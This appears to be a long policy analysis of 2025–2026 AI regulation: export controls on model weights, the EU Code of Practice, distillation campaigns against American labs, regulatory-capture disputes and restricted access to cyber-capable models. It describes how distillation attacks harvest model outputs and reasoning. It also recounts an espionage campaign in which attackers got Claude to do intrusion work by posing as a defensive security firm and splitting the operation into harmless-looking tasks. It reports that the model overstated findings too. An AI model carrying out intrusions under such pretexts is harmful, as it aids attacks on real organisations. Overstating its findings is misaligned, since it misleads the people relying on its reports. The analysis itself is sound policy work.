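| Who could apply | Companies based in the US or the 18 allies | Companies based anywhere except arms-embargoed countries |
| What it covered | Data centres almost anywhere, with one approval | Data centres in one country per approval |
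| Limit on chips | 7% of the company's total in any one country outside the group, 25% in all of them together | The equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs per country over two years |
| Time for a decision | 30 days for a complete application | No deadline |
| Further demands | None beyond the standard conditions | A list of customers, and possibly assurances between governments |

Critics objected that this suited the largest American cloud companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis called the rule regulatory capture in Microsoft's favour, and Oracle attacked it before BIS published it.

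The rule's text gives the objection some support. Under universal status, a company with two million chips could have put 140,000 of them in Brazil, while one with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there. Since 1,400 chips are too few for a serious data centre, the smaller company would have had to seek national status or individual licences to build anything larger. The biggest cloud providers also had services certified at FedRAMP High already. A newcomer would have had to reach that level first, although it could apparently have done so through an assessor, without a federal agency to sponsor it.

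Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence. The White House expected this exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders, including most from universities and hospitals. Mid-sized companies had the best grounds for complaint, because they were too big for the exemption and too small to gain much from a limit set as a percentage.

Microsoft's behaviour makes regulatory capture harder to believe. In February 2025 it asked the new administration to drop the limits on chips for friendly countries but keep the security standards. It evidently thought it would lose more in sales from the limits than it would gain in protection from competitors. Its support for the security standards is consistent with the charge, since it could meet them easily, but also with a sincere belief in them.

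The complaint about cloud companies also has little to do with openness. A small cloud company serving an open-weight model abroad would have struggled to obtain chips, but the conditions on storing weights would not have applied to that model.

### A rule that nobody enforced

The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not mention open models or the position of smaller cloud providers.

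The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the department had only adopted a policy of not enforcing it. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the rule had never been enforced. The rescission also removed the export category for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, it claimed authority over access to the models themselves, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel.

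The November rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The exemption favours American companies over foreign ones, but it treats a small American cloud provider the same as Amazon.

In the diffusion rule, officials who took theft by foreign states seriously and were free to choose its terms put the burden on closed models near the frontier and exempted open ones. Nobody enforced the rule, so we can't learn from it how a control on weights affects the market.

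### Europe's security commitment

The European Union's AI Act is in force. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign it must show the Commission in another way that they comply.

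The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to protecting these models and the hardware that runs them, so that the risk from theft or unauthorised release stays acceptable. Each company first sets a security goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text does not use that label.

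The Code then lists measures to reach the goal. A signatory keeps a register of every place it stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, limits who can access them, and controls physical access to the machines. It checks the backgrounds of people with access and brings in outsiders to test its defences. Where appropriate, it uses chips that protect the weights while the model runs. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and may phase the measures in as its model becomes more capable.

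This flexibility weakens the standards claim. A start-up that rents its computers does not have to copy the arrangements of a company that owns its data centres, but it must show that its own method works just as well, which takes expertise it may not have.

The Code promises small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply. Its example, an exemption from some reporting, saves paperwork but not the cost of guarding weights. The computing threshold protects small developers much better, because few can afford a training run above 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which a start-up adapting an open-weight model will almost never do.

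The Code's security commitment has two limits that matter for openness. It ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A closed model that only equals the best open one still needs protection. The comparison is harder to make than in the American rule, which named benchmarks. The Code's exemption does not specify which abilities count, and a model might be worse than an open one at most things but better at virology.

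Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Mistral also publishes weights, so the companies that signed were not all closed-model developers.

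The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether the Code has changed anyone's decision to publish.

### The cliff near the frontier

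Critics of lab security have a serious answer to these exemptions. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in the online AI policy magazine AI Frontiers, makes two connected objections.

Laws often exempt models that cost little to train or used little computing power, which helps open developers as long as their models stay below the threshold. When an open model crosses it, the developer reaches what the article calls a regulatory cliff and may face liability with no clear way to comply. Most of the existing guidance comes from the practices of closed developers.

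The other concerns custody of the weights. A closed developer keeps its weights and can control how people use the model, so it can more easily satisfy a licensing scheme, an export control or a vague standard of care. An open developer gives up custody when it publishes, so it can't comply with a law that requires it to keep controlling the model.

Neither objection applies to the diffusion rule's treatment of published weights. The exemption had no upper limit, so an open model could not lose it by becoming more capable, and better open models only raised the threshold for closed ones. Custody of the weights was a burden under the rule, because OpenAI would have needed secure data centres to keep its weights abroad. AI Frontiers counts export controls among the rules that closed developers can satisfy more easily, but this one required nothing of developers that had published their weights.

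The objections have more force in Europe, though not because of the security commitment. The AI Act excuses open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, and under the Code must judge them acceptable before release. This is harder for an open developer than for a closed one, as under SB 1047. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

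So a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights in Europe does not have to secure them but still has to show that releasing them is acceptably safe. This does not make the law unfair to open developers. The AI Frontiers article accepts that access restrictions and filters measurably reduce risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a rule about risk has to take that difference into account. The article would also let governments require outside evaluations before release and a written justification for the decision, which is similar to what the Code requires.

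The article and the Code disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The article argues that powerful open models should be permitted by default, and restricted only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The Code puts the burden on the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. When the evidence is thin, the article's approach favours publishing and the Code's favours waiting. The article supports its position by asserting that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was already contestable in August 2025. Three months earlier, Anthropic had activated stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would give meaningful help with weapons. The article's argument weakens as models improve, while the point about custody doesn't depend on how capable they are.

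The two texts show that demanding weight security does not require treating publication as reckless. Both set detailed rules against the theft of weights but exempt weights that have been published. The exemptions weaken but do not refute a more modest claim, that security rules tend to arrive alongside rules on release, which are harder for open developers to satisfy. Europe's law fits that description, though the American rule did not. Exemptions can also be removed. NTIA deliberately kept restrictions on open models available as a later step, and BIS could have narrowed its exemption by amending the rule.

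Developers may hold back their best models even when no law requires it. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss only two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. It also notes that Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited new safety concerns about publishing its most capable future systems. The United States had no rule against publishing weights at the time and had already abandoned its export control on unpublished weights. Both companies also had commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, and their public statements about safety don't show how much those reasons mattered.

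## The campaign against distillation in 2026

Weight-security rules are meant to keep a model's weights from leaving the developer's computers. In 2026 the leading American labs complained that Chinese competitors were copying their models' abilities without taking the weights, by asking the models millions of questions and training on the answers.

### How a model learns from a rival's answers

Distillation has been ordinary practice for more than a decade. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

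1. It gets access to the model, directly or through a reseller.
2. It sends many questions aimed at one ability, such as repairing faulty computer programs.
3. It collects the answers and throws away the bad ones, for example repairs that fail a test.
4. It trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce each word of the good answers.
5. It may also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, and reinforce the attempts that score well.

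A lab that distils its own model can use the probability the model gave to every possible next word, while a customer of a closed model normally sees only the words the model chose. The most useful text for distillation is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which some labs now hide. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained models on coding and defensive security work, those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries.

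Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model and can run it the same day, given enough hardware, while a distiller gets a large sample of its behaviour. The distiller still needs a capable model of its own to train, chips to train it on, and engineers who can turn raw answers into good training data. The resulting model will usually be weaker than the original, at least outside the abilities the distiller chose to copy.

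Distillation also requires different defences from weight theft. RAND's highest security level, SL5, calls for a sealed device that releases only the model's answers, but a distiller trains on those answers. A lab could therefore meet SL5 and still have its model's abilities copied. To prevent that, it has to check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and hide the model's reasoning.

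### What the accusers counted

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

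Anthropic's counts are much larger. It accused three Chinese labs on 23 February. On 10 June it wrote about Alibaba to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the figures. A threat report in September raised the count for Alibaba and named seven labs in all, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

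| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts Anthropic called fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February | Over 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
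| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap by about five weeks, so the counts should not be added together.

In February, Anthropic explained in some detail how it had identified the labs. It compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

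Outsiders can't check most of this without the logs. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude heavily could reach without distilling anything, so the evidence is in how the accounts behaved together. Anthropic also says that resellers mix distillation traffic with other customers' requests, which makes an exact count harder to trust.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American government's accusation of copying and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. On 9 September it repeated that the charges had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI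 Model Distillation Attacks*.

### The 18 days before Kimi K3

Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote in a post that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier model*).

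The dates give reason to doubt that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article on the technology policy site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) wrote that several people he had spoken to could not see how Moonshot had had time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June under a Commerce Department order, and restored it on 1 July, so it was on general sale for about 18 days before K3 came out. Training a model as large as K3 from scratch normally takes months, so Fable's answers cannot have been the foundation of K3. But a developer can add a last round of training in days, so Moonshot had enough time to use Fable's answers for that.

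The government repeated the accusation in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory to industry, says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving models of Fable's class, which gives the claim some support.

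The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, GPT-5 came out that August, and Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain some of the discrepancy, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both came out after the period the agencies give. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published it for anyone to download and use, so nobody needed a false account to learn from it.

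OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. It reported 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each, and said the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no evidence for this. Most of the activity came after K3's release, so it is weak evidence of how Moonshot made K3.

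### How much the copying contributed

The accusers disagree on how much distillation has helped. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances depended "in significant part" on extracted abilities. The three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development. Techdirt's Masnick thought the K3 claims were somewhat exaggerated and noted a dispute over which part of training distillation helps.

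An independent measurement would require the Chinese labs' training records, but published figures allow a rough check. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and those models did well on mathematics and coding tests. A distiller that starts with a decent model therefore does not need hundreds of millions of answers.

By that measure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Alibaba's 151 million are more than enough to matter, even if the companies discarded most of them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of what it used in its own experiment. They may have helped with particular tasks, but they are poor evidence that DeepSeek owes its position to Anthropic. The exchanges OpenAI complained about might add a lot to DeepSeek's total, but OpenAI published no comparable count with its memo.

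Distillation on this scale still does not replace the rest of training. If each of Alibaba's exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion, or about 1% of the 13 trillion tokens that reportedly went into GPT-4. "Core" is therefore too strong a word for distillation's role in the whole process, but it may be fair for the final stage, in which a model learns to write software, use tools and work through long tasks. Anthropic says those are the abilities the labs wanted.

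### Theft, fraud or breach of contract

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the strongest language. On 21 July he said that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, the United States could sanction them "because of this theft". RAND had already described distillation in terms of theft two years earlier, when it listed it among the ways to steal weights.

Masnick called Bessent's description nonsense. He likened distillation to reading, because a model produces an answer, compares it with a better one and adjusts. He also thought the complaint hypocritical coming from companies that had trained on whatever they could find. For Anthropic, that included a library of pirated books, which led to a large settlement with authors. American labs still face lawsuits from media organisations and artists over their training data.

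This is a good argument against the labs' moral position, but it doesn't fully defend the distillers, because both may have taken things they had no right to. A lab that argues in court that learning from other people's books is lawful cannot easily make the broad claim that learning from its own model's answers is theft. American copyright also protects only human authorship, so the lab would have trouble claiming copyright in those answers. The model's hidden reasoning might still qualify as a trade secret, because the lab tries to keep customers from seeing it.

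"Theft" is a poor word for distillation in other ways too. Anthropic still has Claude after someone distills it. The agencies say the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, so they paid something, though less than the labs wanted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database.

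If the accusations are true, "fraud" is a better term than "breach of contract", which is too mild. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it says the labs opened accounts under false pretences and replaced those it banned. Calling this fraud also limits the objection to the deception, so it does not extend to honest distillation.

The choice of word matters to anyone who competes with the leading labs. The labs' terms generally forbid customers, whether in Texas or Shanghai, to use a model's answers to train a competing one. If breaking this term became a security offence, the government would be enforcing a ban on competition that the incumbents wrote. This would especially burden developers of open-weight models, who often use a stronger model's answers because they can't afford to pay people to write examples.

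Government officials have mostly avoided going that far. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation is vital to open innovation, according to Cointelegraph's *White House accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic tech for K3* (2026), and objected to large-scale covert extraction. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, similarly describes distillation as a widely used technique but says that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns and call for targeted legal and commercial remedies. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although both had complained about distillation.

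The letter does not define unlawful extraction. The number of requests alone is a poor test, because a large, legitimate customer can send as many as a distiller. False identities and attempts to evade a ban are better evidence, and a test based on them would not cover a developer who buys answers openly.

### Catching up for less

The case for acting against distillation is partly about money and computing power. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, fears that China will stay 6 to 12 months behind, copy American models for "5 to 10% of the spend", and then overtake the United States when American investment falters. That percentage is only an assertion. The agencies argue more carefully that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If a leader pays for experiments and a follower gets the results cheaply,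 the leader has less reason to pay for more.

Anthropic connects distillation to American export controls on chips. Observers had taken fast Chinese progress as a sign that the controls were failing. Anthropic replies that much of the progress came from American models, and that extraction at scale needs advanced chips anyway. The point is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to test, because slow Chinese progress can be credited to the controls and fast progress blamed on cheating, and both then favour tighter controls.

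The other concern is safety. Anthropic says illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of Zhipu (Z.AI), which Anthropic says distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models. A distiller can copy a model's hacking skill and leave out its refusals. It would also have to build its own account monitoring and filters, because training on a model's answers doesn't copy them.

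Anthropic wrote in February that the danger "multiplies" if distilled models are open-sourced. This concern is more about publishing than copying, since it applies to any dangerous open-weight model, however its developer trained it. A distilled model that adds nothing to what people can already download poses little additional risk. The safety argument therefore supports testing powerful models before release, whoever makes them. It supports punishing distillation specifically only to the extent that copying brings dangerous abilities to the public sooner, which it probably does for models close to the frontier.

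Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the campaign. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how defensible the company's lead would be against China. But Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies costs it revenue, which is evidence that it takes the security argument seriously. The refusal may also contribute to distillation. Lawfare describes a grey market that exists to sell Chinese customers access to American models and produces logs for distillation as a by-product.

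### Penalties proposed and defences built

Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to restrict China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that labs could share information about distillation, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). The letter also suggested that the government "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs. Sharing warnings would raise few competition concerns if small developers received them too. OpenAI already shares some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, so antitrust law can't prevent all sharing.

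By early December these requests and Bessent's warning had led to more proposals than penalties. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. American companies need a licence to export to organisations on that list. A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the administration to use the list. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report in which the chairmen of two House committees recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

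The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides introduced in October, is milder. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, explains that the bill would require NIST, a federal standards agency, to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them. The standards would concern attackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, although NIST's director could designate others. NIST would have to distinguish attacks from normal sharing among open models. Voluntary standards would place little burden on an American start-up and might save it some engineering. If the standards became compulsory, though, a publisher of open weights could not meet them, since anyone who downloads a model can generate as many answers as they like.

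The labs have meanwhile done much to protect themselves from distillation. Anthropic said in October that, on early evidence, new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in one of its tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If these results last, they weaken the case for sanctions, because the labs can prevent most of the harm on their own. But these defenses will not stop everything. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that Chinese labs can also buy other people's conversations with the models, which is much harder to prevent.

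These defences can harm ordinary customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that customers may be charged for requests the filters block. A business that sends a million requests a month could lose several hundred of them. O'Shei objects that users need the hidden reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The agencies also advise labs to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A customer wrongly suspected of it would get worse answers and might never find out.

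## Threat reports, restricted releases and federal review, 2025–2026

Nobody outside Anthropic could check its distillation counts without its logs, and the same is true of many warnings closed labs give about their own models. Critics say the labs exaggerate these dangers to win rules that suit them. Testing that charge requires evidence about the dangers and about who gained from the government's response.

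### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech about his fear of the technology his company sells. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

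Clark asked for little in the speech that would keep competitors out. He urged the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, child safety and models that pursue the wrong goals, and he did not mention licences or open models. Sacks could fairly have pointed to one passage, where Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready for it. That could be ordinary preparation or a plan to exploit fear, and the speech alone isn't enough to tell which.

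Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive responded a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers.

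The exemption is good evidence, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to propose it. Amodei overstated it slightly, since smaller developers of frontier models still have some reporting duties under SB 53. The argument about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could easily want more start-ups that pay to build apps on Claude and fewer that compete with it by training or publishing their own models.

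Sacks was still making the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his response to a second-hand story that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Even if he had, a boast about the company's prospects would not show why Anthropic supported a particular law.

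### The espionage report and LeCun's reply

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the threat report that drew the sharpest version of the charge. According to the report, a group working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

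The human attackers chose the targets, and their software divided each operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The attackers told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with a defensive test. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

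Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then still Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reproduces the rest of the post, in which LeCun wrote that these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta published open models, but The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that LeCun was reportedly about to leave the company, so its interests may not explain his view.

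The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes several security specialists who had a more practical complaint, that Anthropic's report gave no technical traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. Reports of this kind usually include them so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same attacker. The security company Volexity had published such traces a month earlier in a report on a different group that it believed was using AI. Anthropic also corrected its public summary the day after publishing it. The summary had described thousands of requests per second, but the true figure was thousands in total at the peak, often "multiple per second".

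The critics had good reason to distrust the details, but the missing traces do not show that Anthropic invented the attack. Anthropic also admitted in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes produced passwords that did not work. It called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which makes the report less alarming.

LeCun's explanation of the motive fits the report poorly. The attackers misused one of Anthropic's own closed models. In the report, Anthropic advised defenders to use AI and developers to invest in safeguards, but proposed no law and no restriction on open models. It said it keeps releasing models that can be used this way because defenders need the same abilities, which sounds more like a sales argument than a request for regulation.

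The report indirectly helps closed labs because Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. But a security researcher known as the Grugq asked why China's hackers had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. A plausible answer is that the open Chinese models of 2025 were less suited to the job. If so, their marginal risk for this sort of attack was still small.

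### Who could use Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to sell a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software, offered them up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

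Anthropic's models then became available to different people over the year, and from June the US government had a say in it.

| Date in 2026 | Models | Who could use them | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic, after working with the government |
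| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5, vetted partners for Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with a government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public again for Fable 5, some US organisations for Mythos 5 | The government, then Anthropic |
| 6 October | Several models, including Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Anthropic |

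The 11 named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) notes that OpenAI was not in the original group. In June, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity body, became the first EU agency to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the 150 organisations it added that month.

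Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had access, or at most one in a thousand.

This selection favoured large companies. Two of the named partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and they got the model months before most of their smaller competitors could. Anthropic's public reason was to protect the most widely used software. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Large companies make much of that software, so a programme designed only for public safety might have started with many of the same companies. Making small security firms wait until October for a clear way to apply is harder to justify.

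### How dangerous Mythos was

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview's record at finding flaws differs from its record at writing exploits.

The evidence on exploits largely supports Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulation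 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching at the time, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

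Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected a surge in published flaws across the software that AI data centres use, but mostly didn't find one. The counts for NVIDIA's GPU driver, PyTorch, Kubernetes, Docker and the Linux kernel showed no significant change, though published counts may lag behind discoveries because reviewers have too many reports. Glasswing members did report significantly more flaws than similar organisations outside the programme, but members have a reason to advertise their membership, and the researchers had tried many comparisons before this one came out positive.

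Some critics went further and argued that small open models could already do what Mythos did. Their main source is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own system for finding flaws. Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the single function in the FreeBSD operating system where Mythos had found its best-known flaw. All eight found the flaw, including one model that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

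That is much easier than searching a whole operating system. After a reader challenged the result, Fort gave models the repaired function as well. Of the six whose results he lists, only one recognised in all three attempts that the code was now safe, and three never did. If a model wrongly flags 1% of the functions in a program with 100,000 of them, somebody has to check 1,000 false alarms.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, describes a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave the entire file containing each flaw to three leading closed models and two it classed as open, and none found the flaws reliably. When it narrowed the FreeBSD search to the right function, the three closed models identified the flaw every time and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight attempts. Fort's narrow finding therefore holds up fairly well, but it does not show that a cheap model can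 replace Mythos on its own.

Good software around the model can close part of the gap. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the company's scanner, using very small models, searched a whole codebase without being told where to look and found the FreeBSD flaw. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher describes finding new flaws in widely used software with older Claude models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

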